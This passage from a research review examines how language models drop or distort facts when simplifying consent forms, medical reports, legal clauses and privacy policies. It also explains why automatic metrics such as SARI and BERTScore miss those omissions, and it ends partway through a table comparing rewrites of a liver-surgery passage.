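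None of these experiments measured whether readers of a rewrite ask fewer questions, so this danger is plausible but unproven. A plain summary could also lead patients to ask more questions by giving them enough vocabulary to start a conversation. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which patients who received such summaries before their consultations reported better interactions. Patients are more likely to raise a risk if the summary mentions it.

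## What do models lose in consent forms and medical documents?

Patients can't tell what a rewrite has left out, so several research teams have asked doctors and other specialists to judge instead. In most of these studies, the experts rated how good or complete a document seemed. Only a few studies counted lost facts or errors.

### Seven Korean liver-surgery forms

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested forms much like the invented liver-surgery passage. The researchers collected the standard forms for liver resection, the removal of part of the liver, from seven South Korean hospitals. They prompted ChatGPT-4o, since superseded, to rewrite each form for a seventh-grade reader and to ensure that "all essential information is retained".

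The rewrites were nevertheless 30% shorter on average, at 4,241 characters instead of 6,074. Average sentence length fell from 15 words to nine, and two Korean readability indices improved significantly. Seven liver surgeons then scored the forms without knowing which version they were reading. At least two surgeons scored each form, and the highest score any form received was 3. The average score fell from 2.29 to 1.92 for risk descriptions and from 2.21 to 1.71 for overall impression. Scores for benefits and alternatives didn't change significantly.

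With only seven forms, the evidence for a decline is moderate. Neither drop was significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but both were in an analysis that adjusted for differences between hospitals and between raters.

The amount of text that ChatGPT-4o cut doesn't explain the scores. Two forms each lost 26% of their characters, but one form's risk score fell from 2.85 to 1.80, the largest drop in the study, while the other's rose from 1.85 to 2.15. With so few raters per form, some of this difference is probably noise, but it also makes sense that removing repetition does less harm than removing content.

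Oh and colleagues examined the form whose risk score fell most. The rewrite kept most of the listed complications but often left out how serious they were, what they could lead to, and how doctors prevent or manage them. For liver failure and ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen), the missing details included their high probability in certain conditions and later effects such as an electrolyte imbalance. Rewrite A of the invented passage failed in the same way, and a reviewer with a lenient checklist would probably pass both.

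This description comes from the researchers' reading of one of the seven forms, which they chose because its score had dropped. The surgeons reported no explicit omissions but objected that the rewrites were too simple and less professional, so part of the decline may be a reaction to tone. However, a liver surgeon already knows how dangerous liver failure is and may not notice that the form lists it but no longer explains the danger to the patient.

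### Better scores from added content

By contrast, experts rated rewritten consent forms for psychological counseling at Chinese universities higher than the originals. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrote 33 forms in August and September 2025. Five experts scored every version out of 100. The originals averaged 45.33, GPT-5's rewrites 52.54 and Grok-4's 55.49.

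These models were newer than ChatGPT-4o, which may have helped, but the two studies also measured different things. The Chinese prompt asked the models to preserve key information and to supply whatever was missing, in line with ethical guidelines and Chinese law. The experts then checked the forms for 20 topics, such as exceptions to confidentiality, fees, crisis procedures and complaints. For each topic, a form could earn one point for giving it a separate item, two for concrete details and two for steps someone could follow.

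This scoring measures how many checklist items a form covers, not how much of the original content it keeps. A model could delete a university's rule on missed appointments, add a paragraph about data protection and end up with a higher score. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Korean one. It shows that models can fill gaps in poor forms, but not how much of the original content they lost while doing so.

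About two-thirds of the improvement came from concrete details. The models had no access to facts about each university, such as the counseling center's opening hours or emergency contacts, so any details they added had to come from general knowledge of how such services work. The researchers did not systematically check whether the additions were correct or lawful. The score for practical steps barely rose, and the researchers suggest that the models may have avoided inventing procedures.

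Suppose a university counseling center's consent form doesn't mention emergencies, and a model adds, "If you are in crisis, call our counselors at any time, day or night." An expert grading with a checklist would award points for this sentence, but if the center closes at five, a suicidal student who calls at midnight will reach nobody. A false promise of confidentiality could be nearly as harmful, because a student might tell a counselor something that the counselor has to report. In both cases the student has agreed to a service that doesn't exist, and the university may be held responsible for promises it never meant to make.

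Models are still useful for finding gaps in a form. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* advises telling the model to identify missing information rather than invent it. Someone who knows the service can then fill the gaps.

### Consent forms written from scratch

When a model writes a consent form from scratch, there is no original form to compare it with, so experts can judge its quality but not its coverage. In *Quality of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Conventional Informed Consent Documents in Shoulder Surgery* (Leonidou, 2026), 20 shoulder surgeons rated documents for four operations without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. Half were ChatGPT's, and the others came from Orthoconsent, a website that the British Orthopaedic Association supports.

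ChatGPT's documents and the conventional ones did not differ significantly in completeness. ChatGPT's scored higher on clinical accuracy and suitability for clinical use, but lower on risk communication. As in Korea, experts saw a weakness in how the model's text explained risks. The differences were modest and varied with the operation. Surgeons preferred the conventional documents for two operations and ChatGPT's for a type of shoulder replacement. It isn't clear from the scores whether the weaker risk sections lacked numbers, played down serious harm or were harder to follow.

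In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 8x22B, an open model, write the key-information section that opens a consent form for four studies, using each study's research protocol. Eight raters, who all co-wrote the paper, found the model's sections about as accurate and complete as the human-written ones. For risks and discomforts, the model averaged 2.63 out of 3 and the human writers 2.38, a difference that could be due to chance. The four studies concerned the care of newborns, mouth bacteria, COVID-19 tests and a digital health pilot. Judging by their titles, none tested a drug or an operation, so there may have been few serious risks for the model to miss.

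The readability checklist that Shi and colleagues used also works against full disclosure, because it gives a point to texts that avoid comparing the numerical probabilities of risks. A text could lose that point by including a sentence such as this invented one: "Headaches affect 20 in 100 people who take the drug and 10 in 100 who take a placebo." Yet that comparison shows readers how much of the risk comes from the drug. Shi and colleagues had also prompted the model to refine its text according to this checklist, so its high score partly shows that it followed instructions. Its most striking advantage, 100% against 0% for "actionability", depends on a single item about whether the text explains how to give consent.

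### Counts of lost facts

Some researchers have not checked whether simplified documents keep their content. Briva-Iglesias and Peñuelas Gil (2025), in *Simplifying healthcare communication*, had GPT-4o simplify 100 consent forms for cancer treatment and judged the results only by readability formulas. A short prompt lowered the reading grade from 13.9 to 11.3, while a long prompt with detailed plain-language guidance lowered it only to 12.1. They conclude that minimal prompts may be best. The short prompt did score better on the formulas, but this could be partly because it cut more content. They have published all the texts, so other researchers could check this.

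Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, counted losses directly, but in abstracts of medical research articles rather than consent forms. Between March and May 2025, they had six models rewrite 100 abstracts for different reading levels and lengths. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Llama, all since superseded. GPT-4 listed every link between a disease and a related factor in each text, such as liver failure and cirrhosis, and checked which ones the rewrites kept. Two researchers reviewed 30% of GPT-4's work and found errors in less than 10% of it.

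Overall, the rewrites kept about half of the original links. Versions for middle-school readers lost more than versions for postgraduates, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Even when Chen and Wang asked for a text 75% longer than the original, the models lost about a third or more of the links.

These figures probably overstate what patients would miss. Research abstracts contain many findings that matter only to other researchers, and the first prompts specified a reading level or a length without an instruction to keep everything. A second set of prompts included an instruction to stick to the source, but this had little effect on most models. GPT-4 may also have overlooked some paraphrases. When it rechecked the links it had first counted as new, it classified most of them as reworded versions of original ones.

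In another respect the method is too lenient, because a link records only that a disease and a factor are related, without any number, severity or condition. If a rewrite changed "1 in 100 patients have liver failure, which can be fatal" to "some patients have liver failure", the method would still count the link between the operation and liver failure as kept. Chen and Wang's count would therefore miss nearly all the losses that Oh and colleagues describe, so it can't confirm them.

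Causes and disease mechanisms made up at least 40% of the lost links, and complications and risk factors about 24%. Models therefore drop complications and risk factors regularly, but these figures are shares of all losses and don't show which kinds of link models are most prone to dropping. Causes were probably the most common kind to begin with, because the abstracts came from a collection about how chemicals and diseases are related. GPT-4 also followed a rule that gave causes priority when a link fit several categories.

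### Errors that could harm a patient

Counting lost facts gives a missing laboratory detail the same weight as a missing treatment option. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had doctors judge how serious each error was. A molecular tumor board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatments based on the genetics of a patient's tumor. At a hospital in Essen, Germany, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, turned the board's records on 25 cases into explanations for patients, once from instructions alone and once with an expert-written example for each section.

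Two oncologists checked each of the 50 explanations against the board's record, paragraph by paragraph. They recorded 253 errors, which affected 16% of the paragraphs. Their rules allowed added explanations where a lay reader needs them.

Errors that could harm the patient appeared in five of the 25 documents the model wrote from instructions alone and in 10 of the 25 it wrote with examples. The difference could be due to chance, but the oncologists could often see how the examples had caused errors. In six documents, the model had copied content from the examples, sometimes recommending a drug that wasn't meant for that patient.

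The largest group of dangerous errors, in 12 documents, came from the model misjudging what was clinically relevant. Sometimes it explained a mutation that didn't affect treatment, and sometimes it left out a secondary option, such as genetic counseling or referral to a clinical trial. A patient can't ask about a trial that the document never mentions, and British courts require doctors to tell patients about every reasonable alternative. Other errors were more common than omissions. Awkward or incorrect language was the most common type in documents written from instructions alone, and factual errors were the most common in those written with examples.

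These documents are closer to summaries than simplifications, because even the hospital's own expert writes patient versions that are much shorter than the board's records. Some loss is intended, so the oncologists' judgments of relevance are more useful here than a coverage figure.

### Why do radiology reports do better?

Results for radiology reports, which describe what a scan shows, are much more favorable. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4. Clinicians rated the rewrites 4.53 out of 5 for completeness on average. About 7.2% of the rewrites contained an error and 0.9% a clinically significant one, although the second figure comes from only two studies.

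The more recent *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* (MGRI Blog, 2026) reports a similar result. Two neuroradiologists checked simplified reports for omissions, fabrications and imprecise statements, and found few clinically relevant errors.

Models can lose half the facts in an abstract and still get 4.53 for completeness partly because the clinicians were giving an overall impression, and a text that lost only facts they considered unimportant would still satisfy them. The documents also differ. A radiology report is usually short and concerns one patient, and Alabed and colleagues list longer text as a drawback of the rewrites. The Korean consent forms, by contrast, shrank by almost a third. There is less need to leave anything out when explaining a few findings than when condensing pages of risks.

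*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), a study of cardiology patients, gives this explanation some support. Twelve medical experts judged simplified hospital discharge summaries. They agreed that the result was complete in 78% of their ratings when the model rewrote the whole document at once, and in 92% when it worked through the document in segments. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and agreement that the text was correct fell slightly, from 85% to 80%.

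What is lost also depends on the model. Researchers at Carlos III University in Madrid trained small models, with at most seven billion parameters, on 50 medical reports and plain-language versions written by accessibility experts. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) reports that all four families of models sometimes removed key clinical details, invented or altered data, and produced incoherent passages, but it doesn't say how often. Hospitals like small models because they can run them without sending patient data elsewhere. However, the faults of small models are poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far larger.

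### Which details go missing?

Doubt is easy to lose in medical text because it often depends on one word, as when "possible fracture" becomes "fracture". *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (2026), a review, reports a combined rate of about 2–7% of outputs for fabrications and distorted qualifiers. It also describes a recurrent loss of nuance but gives no figure for it. The review notes that clinicians agreed only weakly with one another when rating accuracy, so there is reason for caution about every expert score in this field.

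Models may also leave out what a patient should do next, and they do so more often for people who write less technically. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk medical questions, varying the wording between precise medical terms and the looser language of someone with less health knowledge. All five models gave less key information and fewer concrete next steps in response to the looser wording, even though nobody had asked for a shorter answer. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

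The effect was small, at about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, whereas the best and worst models differed by almost 0.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers against a list of required content for each question. The test also covered only answers to questions, not rewrites of documents. If the pattern holds for rewriting, a patient who asks in simple words could receive a less complete version of the same form than one who writes like a doctor.

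The evidence for the different kinds of loss varies a great deal in quality.

| Detail | Evidence of loss | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complications and risk factors | About 24% of lost links in Chen and Wang | Count by GPT-4, with human checks |
| Treatment options | Among the dangerous errors in Pakull and colleagues | Count by oncologists |
| Next steps | Slightly fewer after looser wording in Xu and colleagues | Scores from a model judge |
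| Uncertainty | Distorted qualifiers in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* | Count that includes fabrications |
| Severity | Missing from a form in Oh and colleagues | Researchers' reading of one form |
| Exceptions and special conditions | Higher risk in certain conditions, missing from the same form | Researchers' reading of one form |
| Frequency | No separate measurement in these studies | None |

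The gap for frequency is surprising because numbers are the easiest content to trace. Software could list every percentage and every "1 in 100" in a consent form and search for each in the rewrite, although a person would still have to check that the number describes the same risk. Exceptions are harder to trace because phrases like "unless your heart doctor says otherwise" have no fixed form that a program could search for. A dropped exception is also the omission an expert is most likely to miss, because the remaining instruction still looks correct.

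## What do models lose in contracts and laws?

Contracts and laws depend on exceptions even more than medical forms do. Researchers have tested whether models keep these exceptions, but mostly on isolated passages and with models that have since been replaced.

### Insurance clauses in Quebec

In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) built FrJUDGE, a French collection for testing whether simplified insurance clauses keep their legal meaning. One of their reasons was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misstated the rules for bereavement fares.

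The researchers took 297 passages of one to five sentences from Quebec's standard home and car insurance forms, choosing only those that a readability formula graded as college level. They prompted the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to simplify each passage while keeping its meaning. Five law students then compared the rewrites with the originals.

The students judged legal meaning, defined as how well a text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". This is stricter than ordinary meaning. "Automobile" and "vehicle" are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech, but a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile under Quebec law, so swapping the words could change what a policy covers.

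Each student first placed a rewrite in one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or completely wrong (1). Starting from the top of the band, they then took off a point for each error they found:

- an omission, such as a missing limit on how much the insurer will pay
- a hallucination, such as coverage for a risk that the clause doesn't mention
- an inconsistency, such as alternating between "automobile" and "vehicle"
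- a confusion, where the rewrite contradicts the original, for instance about having to report a claim as soon as possible

Under these rules, a rewrite that drops the payment limit can still score 9 out of 10. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout doesn't count as an inconsistency, even though it can change the coverage, so a student would have to catch it as another kind of error.

Any two students gave the same score only 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) re-analyzed the scores with a version of alpha that counts a 9 and a 10 as near-agreement, and got only 0.33. Three students averaged 7.6 and the other two averaged 4.3. For 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Neither the model nor the students were given the rest of the policy,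 so the students may have imagined different contexts for the same clause.

Beauchemin and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurred, but according to Baral, omission was the most common. One published example shows how small an omission can be. In the original, part of an exclusion no longer applies "under the following conditions". GPT-4 Turbo changed this to "under certain conditions", so a policyholder no longer learns that the conditions come next.

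### A trained score for legal meaning

Beauchemin and colleagues used the students' ratings to train JUDGEBERT, a small French language model that predicts the average rating. On passages not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ratings. The next-best measure, a general-purpose similarity score called BERTScore, reached 0.46. Most of the competing measures were built for English, which put them at a disadvantage.

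The researchers also ran two sanity checks. A text paired with itself should score at least 99%, and two unrelated texts should score at most 1%. Several existing measures passed the first check, but none passed the second. JUDGEBERT failed both until the researchers added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its training data. Its scores then had a correlation of 0.97 with the expected scores. However, the test set included the same sort of easy pairs, which raised even BERTScore's correlation from 0.46 to 0.94, so the earlier figure of 0.74 is a better guide to how JUDGEBERT handles real rewrites.

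A score can pass the sanity checks without being able to detect a changed rule. Baral points out that a simple count of shared words would pass them too, and proposes a harder test in which a sentence stays almost the same but "must" becomes "may". Baral did not run JUDGEBERT on this test.

Baral also found that the change in length between original and rewrite had a correlation of 0.64 with the students' ratings. JUDGEBERT may therefore work largely because it penalizes shorter texts. That helps find rewrites that have lost a lot, but not one that has lost only the word "unless". Baral recommends using such scores to decide which clauses a person should review first, but never using them to approve a clause for publication.

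### Missing exceptions in Vietnamese law

*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) counts errors by type in models' explanations of Vietnamese law. Le chose 60 articles from the penal code, civil code and land law, favoring ones with several exceptions, abstract terms or a chain of reasoning. Four models explained each article twice "in simple terms for a layperson" and added a practical example, giving 120 answers per model. Five law students rated the answers' accuracy and recorded the errors, and 253 people without legal expertise rated readability.

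| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 5) | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| Readability (out of 5) | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.41 | 4.93 |
| Exceptions omitted | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Core elements omitted | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Rules oversimplified | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Terms misinterpreted | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Content invented | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
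| Wrong or irrelevant examples | 33 | 52 | 42 | 40 |
| All errors | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |

Each model omitted exceptions about 20 times in 120 answers, whereas the other legal errors in the table varied widely between models. Even Grok-1, which Le considers the safest of the four, omitted them 21 times. Omitting exceptions therefore seems to be a general risk of explaining law simply rather than a weakness of one model, although four models of about the same age are a small sample.

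Omissions account for 165 of the errors Le reports, compared with 110 incorrect examples and 98 misinterpreted terms. Le names the latter two as the most common failures because omissions are split into two categories.

The accuracy ratings hid many of these errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score but also the most errors, even though the same students did both assessments. Le attributes this to the model handling the easier parts of each article well, which masked its failures on the hardest parts. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on overall ratings, because a reader's case may depend on the part the model got wrong.

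The prompt called for an explanation rather than a full rewrite, so the models could reasonably omit some content. It also called for an example, which created room for mistakes that a plain rewrite would not contain.

The students recorded no cases in which a model left out information from another article that the text referred to. This is hard to believe because, according to Le's description, the prompt contained only the article itself, so a model would have needed to know the other article from its training. More likely, few of the 60 articles depended on others, or the students didn't look up the references.

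### How a rule loses its exception

Splitting a long legal sentence makes it easier to read, but it can separate a rule from its exception.

Garimella, Sancheti and colleagues (2022), in *Text Simplification for Legal Domain*, ran pre-chatbot simplification systems on clauses from American company contracts and recorded clear examples of lost meaning. One clause requires a landlord to carry out certain repairs unless the tenant caused the need for them, in which case the tenant must do so. A system trained to split and rephrase sentences moved the exception into a separate sentence and continued, "In this case, then the same shall be made by the Landlords". Read literally, the simplified clause requires the landlord to make the repairs even when the tenant caused the need for them.

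Another system replaced difficult words one by one. It changed both "Landlord" and "Tenant" to "owner", so the clause no longer showed who had to make repairs. In a different contract it changed "lawfully" to "illegally", and the result still scored 0.92 out of 1 on BERTScore.

Current models are unlikely to make such crude mistakes, but the same difficulty arises whenever they split a sentence. Suppose a rewrite of the invented cancellation clause ends with "This does not apply if the goods are defective." A customer can't tell whether the exception applies to the 20% charge, the 14-day limit or the condition that the goods must be unused. Someone checking the rewrite against a list of facts could easily miss this problem, because every fact is still there.

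Human experts drop exceptions too. Garimella and colleagues had two legal experts simplify some clauses. One clause requires a company to give an executive 14 days' written notice of dismissal without cause, unless the employment ends because of death or permanent disability. One expert kept both exceptions, while the other mentioned only death. An executive who loses a job because of a permanent disability could conclude from the second version that the company owed them notice.

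The two experts also differed in their general approach, with one sometimes leaving out details that might not concern an ordinary client and the other keeping most of them. Lawyers don't share a standard that a model could follow, so whoever commissions a legal rewrite has to decide how much detail it should keep.

### Meaning that is somewhere else

A clause often depends on text outside it. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, notes that before readers can apply a provision, they have to find and read each text it refers to, which may contain further references. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) maps the references among the articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and finds a dense network.

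A model that rewrites one passage at a time can't follow such references. GPT-4 Turbo received the Quebec passages without the rest of the policy, so it couldn't check whether the policy defined "automobile". Newer models can read a whole contract at once, which solves this problem unless the definition is in a statute or a separate schedule that the model hasn't received.

Keeping the reference may not be enough either. In the Quebec example, the rewrite kept the reference to "exclusion no. 15", but a policyholder would still have to look up the exclusion to learn what the insurer had agreed to cover. A useful simplification would explain the exclusion, which the model could do only if it had the exclusion's text.

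### Larger collections of simplified legal text

*Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents SIMPLE-LAW, a much larger collection for training and testing models. It contains more than 6,000 legal passages, each paired with a simplified version. The researchers used it to test versions of Mistral, Llama 3.2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. Models with extra training on the task produced significantly better and more factually consistent simplifications than models that were only prompted.

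This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training reduces omissions. Rabbani and colleagues used three general-purpose scores and a check for invented content, which can't detect a dropped exception.

A model trained on simplified texts that leave out exceptions will learn to leave them out. In *LegalSim-PT*, Scalercio, Finatto and Paes (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to simplify Brazilian legal documents. They kept 966,344 pairs of original and simplified texts that passed automatic filters for similarity, readability and vocabulary. The originals average 628 words and the simplified versions 204.

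Scalercio and colleagues report no significant loss of content, and the human ratings seem to support this. In a sample of 40 documents, the simplified versions averaged 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning for the pairs that scored best on the filters, and 4.3 for those that scored worst. But only one person rated each text, and that person was asked whether it kept the main information. Across all the systems they compared, texts that were cut more tended to get lower ratings for meaning (a correlation of 0.43). Even allowing for the repetition in legal documents, a version with a third of the words is closer to a summary than a simplification. A model trained on such pairs would probably learn to summarize.

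### Privacy policies and informed choice

Privacy policies are among the few consumer documents that researchers have studied in large numbers. For *APPSI-139*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had lawyers rewrite 15,692 sentences, one at a time, from the policies of 139 popular apps. The lawyers shortened the average sentence from 27 words to 20. The researchers then trained a small system to select important sentences and rewrite them. When 53 people compared summaries, they chose this system's as the most readable 39% of the time, and those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B about 25% of the time each.

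The survey told participants to consider completeness as well, but nobody counted what the summaries had left out. The system probably loses some material content before it rewrites anything, because it was only about 74% accurate at separating important sentences from unimportant ones. In one sample summary, the section on how users can manage their information contains only a notice that the system found nothing relevant. A reader can't tell whether the policy gives users no such options or the system missed them.

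*(Mis-)Informed Consent* (Pervez, Rahat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written summaries change people's decisions. The participants were 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan, who had difficulty reading text on their phones. Only two could read an English privacy policy and explain it. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized the privacy policies of 50 apps, most of them for loans and other financial services, in at most 250 words each. The researchers had the summaries translated into Urdu and converted to speech.

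Participants first saw a financial app's store listing and rated how confident they felt about installing it. They rated their confidence again after hearing the summary, and a third time after seeing pictures of what could go wrong, such as a stranger tracking someone's home. At first, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident. After the summary, 86% of the men and 42% of the women were cautious, and after the pictures, 94% and 92% were. These figures are approximate, because the published percentages for the men's first rating add up to 109%.

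Pervez and colleagues conclude that such tools can markedly improve comprehension, but they measured caution instead. The study had no control group, and the researchers had already interviewed the same people about privacy risks, which could have made them cautious even without a summary. An informed user should be warier of an app that copies their contacts than of one that doesn't, but the researchers report no comparison of this kind.

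Some of the caution may come from statements that weren't in the policies. The warning about location access says that the app "may secretly track" the user and mentions blackmail. Predatory loan apps have done such things, but for an honest app the warning would add an unsupported claim. Pervez and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures could scare people away from legitimate financial services.

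Two lawyers checked ten of the summaries and found no serious fabrications, but two summaries needed edits to clarify how the app shares data. Even an accurate summary might not reach everyone who needs it, because eight of the workers had a relative, shopkeeper or other trusted person install apps for them.

### How little is known about consumer contracts

There is much less evidence on contracts than in medicine, where Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies of radiology reports alone. Baral knows of no collection of legal texts besides FrJUDGE, in any language, in which people rated how well rewrites preserve legal meaning. FrJUDGE covers one type of contract and one model from 2024. No published study appears to have compared a complete lease, loan agreement or phone contract with a model's rewrite clause by clause, or estimated what the lost terms would cost a customer.

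Money is one reason data is scarce. Beauchemin and colleagues had about $5,000 to pay their annotators, and they cite an estimate that a well-known collection of whole contracts with expert annotations cost millions. In *Legal Lay Summarization*, Moro, Magnani and Ragazzi (2026) also call scarce data a key challenge for plain-language legal summaries.

Before simplifying a whole contract for a consumer, a model also has to work out which clauses apply. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of service for generative AI products, reports that it was difficult to identify the relevant clauses and to separate those for individual consumers from those for businesses. A model that mistakes a consumer's right for a business term could leave out the whole clause, and a test on passages that researchers have already selected would not reveal the omission.

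## How can lost content be measured automatically?

Comparing every rewrite with its original by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. Readability formulas are calculated from the rewrite alone. Other scores compare the rewrite with a second text, and what they can detect depends on the choice of that text and the direction of the comparison.

### Overlap with a reference text

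The standard score in simplification research is SARI, which Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016) presented in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Simplification*. It requires the original, the rewrite and at least one reference text, meaning a simplified version of the same original by a person. Software breaks the texts into words and short phrases and compares the edits in the rewrite with those in the reference:

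- Keeping: how far do the words that the rewrite keeps from the original match the ones the reference keeps?
- Adding: how far do the new words in the rewrite match the new words in the reference?
- Deleting: what share of the words that the rewrite drops are also missing from the reference?

Each part gives a number from 0 to 1, and SARI is their average, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose the original is "Liver failure, which can be fatal, occurs in 1 of 100 patients" and the reference is "Liver failure affects 1 of 100 patients." Counting single words only, SARI gives 100 to a rewrite identical to the reference and 92 to "Liver failure, which can be fatal, affects 1 of 100 patients." The second rewrite keeps ten words from the original, but the reference keeps six of them. This lowers the score for kept words from 1 to 0.75, while the scores for added and deleted words stay at 1, and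 (0.75 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.92. SARI thus penalizes the rewrite for keeping the warning that liver failure can be fatal. Using several references helps only if some of them keep the warning.

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2024) found in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* that the choice of references affects how well automatic scores agree with human judgments. They also point out the limitations of scores that assess particular editing operations, such as SARI.

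SARI can also fail to show whether a text has become simpler. *THM@SimpleText 2025* (Hofmann, Dauenhauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in SimpleText, a yearly research competition on simplifying scientific texts. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit 9,160 short texts, mostly single sentences. Versions deliberately made harder scored 28.9, versions merely rephrased scored 27.5, and versions simplified with one of the prompts scored 25.9. One reason may be that this prompt limited changes to marked technical terms. More than a third of the texts had none, and unchanged text scores very low on SARI (7.8 here). Even so, SARI is a poor basis for choosing between rewrites if it can score harder text above simplified text. Hofmann and colleagues also suspect a problem with the measure.

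### Scores that reward deletion

A system can raise its SARI score by omitting what the references omit. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes the competition's best sentence-level entry, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and scored 47.43. The prompt tells the model to write like an author of Cochrane's plain language summaries and to "remove statistical details in parentheses". These include confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is, and risk ratios, which compare the risk in two groups. The prompt also tells the model to keep the number of studies and participants.

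In one of Condrey's examples, the simplified version drops a risk ratio of 0.20 and its confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.32 but keeps "7 studies, 105,839 participants". A ratio of 0.20 means one group had a fifth of the other group's risk. Unless the rest of the sentence gives this result in another form, readers learn how many people took part but not how large the difference was.

Condrey justifies these deletions by saying that Cochrane's editorial guidelines call for them, which is largely correct. In *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022) tell writers not to report summary statistics or confidence intervals. But their guidance is for stand-alone summaries of 400 to 850 words, each covering an entire research review. Condrey took examples for the prompt from such summaries, and the competition's references apparently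 come from them too, so a system that imitates them learns to summarize.

The guidance also asks writers to convey the quality of the evidence in plain words, describe its main limitations and mention when a finding applies only to some people. Condrey's prompt includes the ban on statistics but also forbids adding explanations. The model therefore can't replace a confidence interval with a phrase such as "but we are not sure about this result", so the simplified text omits the uncertainty unless another sentence in the original expresses it.

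Condrey's system generates five versions of each sentence and selects one with a formula. Keeping the original's words counts for 40% of the score, the largest share, which works against heavy cutting. But length counts for another 25%, and only versions with 55% to 85% of the original's word count get full marks for it. Rewrite A of the invented liver-surgery passage would get full marks for length, since it has 30 words to the original's 54, or about 56%. Rewrite B conveys all six facts but would lose marks for being too long.

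SARI scores also fall only slightly when a text is cut severely. Condrey used Llama 3.3 70B to simplify whole abstracts, which shortened them to 28% of their length on average. Condrey considers these versions too short to preserve the facts, yet their SARI score was 43.96, only 3.5 points below the winning sentence-level entry. This comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. BLEU, an older score that counts word sequences shared with the reference, fell much further, from 14.21 to 3.26.

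### Similarity of meaning

Overlap scores don't count synonyms that are missing from the reference. BERTScore avoids this by using a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, so "operation" counts as close to "surgery". It matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other, does the same in reverse and combines the average similarities. Researchers can use it to compare the rewrite directly with its original, without a reference.

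BERTScore averages over many words, so one wrong word has little effect on the result. A contract in which "lawfully" had become "illegally" could therefore still score 0.92. JUDGEBERT agreed better with people's ratings of insurance clauses, but perhaps mostly because it penalized short rewrites.

*Making Knowledge Accessible*, a 2025 comparison of biomedical simplifications, shows how little BERTScore may reveal about lost content. Human versions and those by Mistral Small 3 both scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, but the human versions were on average 9% longer than the originals and Mistral's were 17% shorter. The identical scores don't show whether Mistral removed only padding or also removed facts. Its prompt also called for removing confidence intervals. BERTScore had a correlation of at least 0.9 with two scores that count shared words, so it added little to them in this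 experiment.

Readability scores were again a poor guide to preserved meaning in this comparison. Their correlations with meaning-preservation scores were only 0.2 to 0.4 for Mistral and −0.2 to 0.1 for Qwen 2.5.

### Which text has to imply the other?

Entailment is a stricter test than similarity. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Language models can be trained to check this by labeling a statement as entailed by a text, contradicted by it, or neither.

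Most factual accuracy checks test whether the original entails each statement in the rewrite. This catches unsupported additions, but a rewrite that leaves out almost everything can still pass. To find omissions, the checker has to test whether the rewrite entails each claim in the original. The table shows how a careful human reader would apply both checks to the liver-surgery passage.

| Rewrite | Statements supported by the original | Original facts conveyed |
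|---|---|---|
| "About 5 in 100 people have a bile leak." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 6 |
| Rewrite A | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Rewrite B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
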